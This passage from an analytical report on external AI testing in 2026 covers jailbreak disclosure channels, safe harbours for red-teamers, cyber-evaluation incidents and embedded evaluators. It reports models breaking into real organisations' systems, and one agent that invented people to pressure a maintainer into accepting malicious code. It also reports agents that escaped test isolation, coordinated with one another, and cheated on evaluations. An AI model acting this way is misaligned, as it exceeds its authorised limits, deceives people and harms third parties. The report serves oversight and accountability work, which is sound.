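Under CNAS's proposal, CAISI and the NSA would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak and try variations of it on models from across the industry. They would then grade it on CNAS's four axes and choose a response, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. If this process had existed in June, government testers might have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before the Commerce Department acted, and officials wouldn't have had to rely on Amazon or Anthropic.

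Giving this job to the government has a drawback. Developers have known since June that a jailbreak report can get a product taken off the market, which gives them a reason to play down reports about their own models and perhaps to exaggerate reports about a competitor's. A process with fixed steps and published criteria would reduce that risk, but under the CNAS proposal, the same government would still grade the jailbreak, punish the developer and decide what the public learns.

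CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It passes them to every affected company, sets a deadline for fixes and then publishes advisories, so a company can't suppress a finding indefinitely. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of flaws in AI models into this process. CERT/CC can't force developers to respond, so the tool will be of little use if they ignore the reports.

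The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets members such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks. This could solve the problem of jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, but it doesn't give outside researchers anywhere to send a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

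They eventually want one independent clearinghouse to do most of these jobs. It would check who the researchers are, grade their findings against a public standard, notify developers and governments at the same time, and pay bounties from a fund that developers pay into. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model and how long the fixes took. In the meantime, they want developers to narrow their non-disclosure agreements, publish their marking schemes and let an independent expert hear appeals.

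A clearinghouse would need many skilled graders. At DEF CON in 2024, judging 200 reports on one fairly weak model was the hardest part of the contest. A clearinghouse would have to judge biological and cyber jailbreaks of the strongest models, and there could be very many. Gleave's group found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested by combining simple public techniques.

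In July 2026, the White House also launched a clearinghouse, which Moussouris discussed on her company's blog. It coordinates the repair of ordinary software flaws, including those that AI models find, and isn't a channel for reporting jailbreaks.

### Legal protection for testers

None of these channels helps a researcher who is afraid to look for jailbreaks. Developers' usage policies generally forbid attempts to get harmful answers, so an uninvited tester can lose an account or face legal action. Companies often promise not to pursue people who report security flaws in good faith, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that these promises may not cover jailbreaks if the security programme excludes them.

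*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for that testing (a technical one). Invited testers already get much of this protection. OpenAI, for instance, stopped its system from banning UK AISI's accounts. The proposal would extend similar protection to researchers the developer hadn't invited.

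*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes combining this protection with standard report forms, broader disclosure programmes and a shared system for sending a report to every affected developer. FLARE-AI follows the idea of a shared system. Anthropic's open cyber programme provides part of the broader disclosure, for one model and one kind of harm.

A technical safe harbour is harder to run than a legal one, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. A developer that trusts everyone who makes that claim loses one of its main defences against real attackers, but if it vets each person itself, it is again choosing its own critics. A university or another independent body could do the vetting instead. A developer's promise not to sue wouldn't stop a government from prosecuting researchers, so those working on weapons or hacking would still need protection in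 law.

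## Tests that reached real systems, and outside testing as a requirement, July to December 2026

In the same summer as the Fable 5 dispute, models under test attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In the first case to become public, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Within a week, Anthropic and UK AISI had found that their own tests had also reached the outside world. In both of those cases, an outside tester had supplied or run the test.

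### Three break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All six runs used the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Claude's task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the model that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online. The earliest incidents date from April, and neither company noticed the connection until late July.

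| Model | Runs | What it did | What it did when the target began to look real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Decided it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

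Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, though it warned that three accidents in three different scenarios are not a controlled comparison. But in September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for the open connection, but it is harder to accept for the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real and attacked it anyway. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

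The incidents were also so rare that spot checks would probably have missed them. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 records would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed anything either. Checking every route to the internet before the first run would have been much easier than finding the damage afterwards, and Anthropic lists such a check among the precautions both companies could have taken.

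Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and told Irregular and the affected organisations four days later. It promised to monitor evaluation records continuously and to check its vendors' work more rigorously. At the end of August it said it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

### UK AISI's own runs

On 28 July UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute had been comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July.

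In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run harmful code. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only someone's vigilance prevented harm.

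Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The real gap between the models may be smaller than these counts imply, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts it had set up. A tester who treats each run as a separate experiment would count such a chain of events several times.

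UK AISI had deliberately allowed the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full capabilities. In March the institute had published a test of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes (the sealed environments in which they run), but passing such a test would have made no difference here because no agent had to break out.

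UK AISI had some warning. On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. It says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

The task's design contributed to the problem, because in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. The institute had also never told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, which its technical report lists as one of five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

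Clearer instructions probably would have helped, as they did in UK AISI's later simulations with Astra, but they can't replace containment. With clearer instructions, 2 runs in 500 in those simulations still included malicious actions. At that rate, a set of runs as large as the one Anthropic reviewed would include more than 500 with malicious actions.

UK AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default, and the institute is building controls over which parts of the network an agent can reach. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, along with checks that each task has a legitimate solution. By 1 October it had made some security changes and said it had more work to do.

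Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether these incidents were a stunt to advertise the power of the developers' models. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's account, because the institute doesn't sell models and it published a long list of its own mistakes.

### Why outside testers are especially exposed

Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in all three incidents. It had removed some of them because a test of a model's underlying abilities is less informative when a classifier keeps interrupting. UK AISI did the same. Removing safeguards for this reason also removes protection against accidents.

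Outsiders have worked with unguarded models since 2022, but the risk used to be that dangerous text would leak. Someone still had to read the text and act on it. An agent with internet access can act before anyone reads its output, and it can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

Cutting every agent off from the internet would be safer but would make some results less useful, because real attackers have internet access and a test without it can understate what they could do with the model. UK AISI instead keeps some access and controls it closely, which requires engineers and people to watch the runs.

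Anthropic now argues that an evaluation environment needs the same security as any other system that runs its models, and it wants its vendors to meet that standard. Small testing organisations may struggle to do so. Even UK AISI, with about 100 staff and a security team, took up to three days to notice what its agents were doing. A non-profit with a dozen employees could avoid much of the expense of securing its own environment by testing on the developer's premises, but it would then depend on the developer for equipment as well as permission.

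Responsibility can also easily become unclear when one company supplies the model and another the environment. Anthropic and Irregular seem to have had different beliefs about the internet connection for months. Anthropic chose to handle the repairs as if it were entirely at fault, which is sensible for a developer with more resources than its contractors. It would be safer still to agree before the first run on who checks the connection and who can stop the test.

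Gray Swan faces a harder version of the problem because its public contests are open to almost anyone. It puts only guarded models in its public Arena and keeps unguarded ones for closed contests with vetted people. Gray Swan also attacks its own simulated environments, and pays or invites third parties to attack them, to see whether an agent could escape. During contests, it watches for signs that an agent has escaped. A human contestant has to direct each agent, and Kahn reports that Gray Swan bans contestants from the current contest and later ones if they ignore a misbehaving agent.

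The rule about human direction makes a person responsible for each agent, which neither Anthropic's nor UK AISI's test seems to have done. It will work less well if agents become too fast for a contestant to follow, because someone who sees a harmful action in the log a minute later can report it but not undo it.

### Outsiders as accident investigators

After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders investigated what had gone wrong, a role that none of the earlier arrangements had included. OpenAI let in two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They had two days on site at first and were invited back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

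Six days was very little time to review so much evidence. METR's August report on the attack found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Working eight hours a day for six days, the three investigators would have had about seven seconds for each message or file.

They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. These flaws matter most for conclusions about motive, such as METR's view that the attacking agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, because such conclusions depend on reading the exchanges closely.

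The inquiry was still worth having because it gave the public an account of the attack that OpenAI hadn't written, and a frank description of its weaknesses. In July Anthropic was discussing a METR review of its own incidents that would give METR every transcript and let it query the models involved. Anthropic was still planning that review at the end of August. UK AISI, which tests models for the government, also asked METR to review its incident.

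Lawsuits could make companies more cautious about outside inquiries. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An outside investigator's report could become evidence in a case like this. A company that fears this may want to control more tightly what investigators see, though refusing an inquiry would also look bad in court.

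### Evaluators inside the companies

The accidents strengthened the case for letting outsiders work inside AI companies before anything goes wrong. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

The main argument of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, is that evaluators who test a finished model through an external interface can't see how a company uses and supervises its models internally. The paper recommends that outside staff examine how developers monitor their own agents, what those agents have permission to do and whether the models are aligned. GovAI wants this work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

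Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same case based on the Hugging Face attack. It argues correctly that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. But embedded evaluators might also have missed it, since OpenAI's own employees had at least as much access and didn't prevent the attack. Outsiders might notice something employees had stopped questioning, but only if they were looking at the right runs at the right time.

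Anthropic started first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun work. The team's six members have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

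Those terms came after some bargaining. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets. Information that would help a rival may also be needed to judge risk, so redactions made for commercial reasons can remove the most important evidence. Mother Jones had reported that this happened to an earlier METR report on Anthropic. With the right to object publicly, reviewers can at least tell readers that something is missing.

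Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access than METR but can publish without approval. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their jobs and terms differ a good deal:

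| Assessor | Time | Subject | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitors | Not announced |
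| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce controls the report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Not announced | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Critics quickly pointed out that this wasn't what Altman had promised, and Transluce agrees. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls Transluce's access "not comparable" to an employee's, although that access includes the models' raw reasoning and at least one model that only OpenAI uses. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded that METR's first assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but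 the agreements support this part of its criticism.

The limits on talking to employees may matter most. Apollo's team can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else at the company who approaches them. A worried employee would be unlikely to come forward on those terms. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, added that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat.

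OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to widen the arrangements. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced a month earlier, shows that broader access was already possible. OpenAI did let the assessors describe the restrictions in public, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its full findings will also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with power over the company will see the parts the public can't.

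Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published its own principles for outside assessment in September, and that one of them was time to fix problems before assessors publish. Such a delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, which anyone could copy, but less sense for a finding that a company ignored its own monitors. Publishing that finding gives an attacker little, so the delay mostly helps the company.

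In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An assessor that reports mainly to a company's researchers may well make the company's models safer, but the public learns less from the assessor's work.

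This work will produce little before 2027. Transluce's pilot ends in mid-January, and Apollo would finish in March even if it had started on the day of the announcement. By December 2026 the public could read METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a pilot review by SecureBio, but no findings from OpenAI's four assessors had been published.

### What companies have to do

No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to give these evaluators access. On 29 September six technology companies, including both, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". Anthropic said the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

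An auditor usually checks whether a company follows its stated rules, while an evaluator tests whether the model or its safeguards work. If either is enough to satisfy the pledge, a company could keep it without letting anybody attack its models. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but worries that OpenAI now measures itself against the accord instead of Altman's stronger promise.

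The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a legal requirement. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. Signatories with the riskiest models agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate them, in addition to their own staff. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so it is unclear whether a few days with a nearly finished model would be enough.

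### Whether there are enough testers

The exception for developers who can't find an evaluator may matter. METR took part in the Hugging Face inquiry, has a team inside Anthropic, is due to carry out two assessments at OpenAI, and was the intended reviewer of both Anthropic's and UK AISI's incidents. It can't simply move people between these jobs. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but METR needs more people to do the same number of jobs as a result.

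Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established practice. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models improve. Unlike bank examiners, who answer to a regulator, METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

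Requiring independence makes the shortage worse. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Many of the organisations with the most practice at breaking models would struggle to meet that requirement, because developers are their main customers. Transluce avoids the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing and facilities. A non-profit can do that for a six-week pilot if donors cover the salaries, but donations would be an unreliable way to fund permanent teams at several companies.

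The new jobs also call for somewhat different people from those trained by bounties and contests. An embedded evaluator has to read training records, question employees and decide whether the evidence supports a company's safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the whole assessment around such claims, with evaluators trying to verify or disprove them. A talented jailbreaker might be good at disproving a claim that a monitor catches misbehaviour, and METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitors requires that skill. Most of the other work is closer to auditing or scientific review, and a high place on a contest leaderboard is weak evidence that someone can do it.
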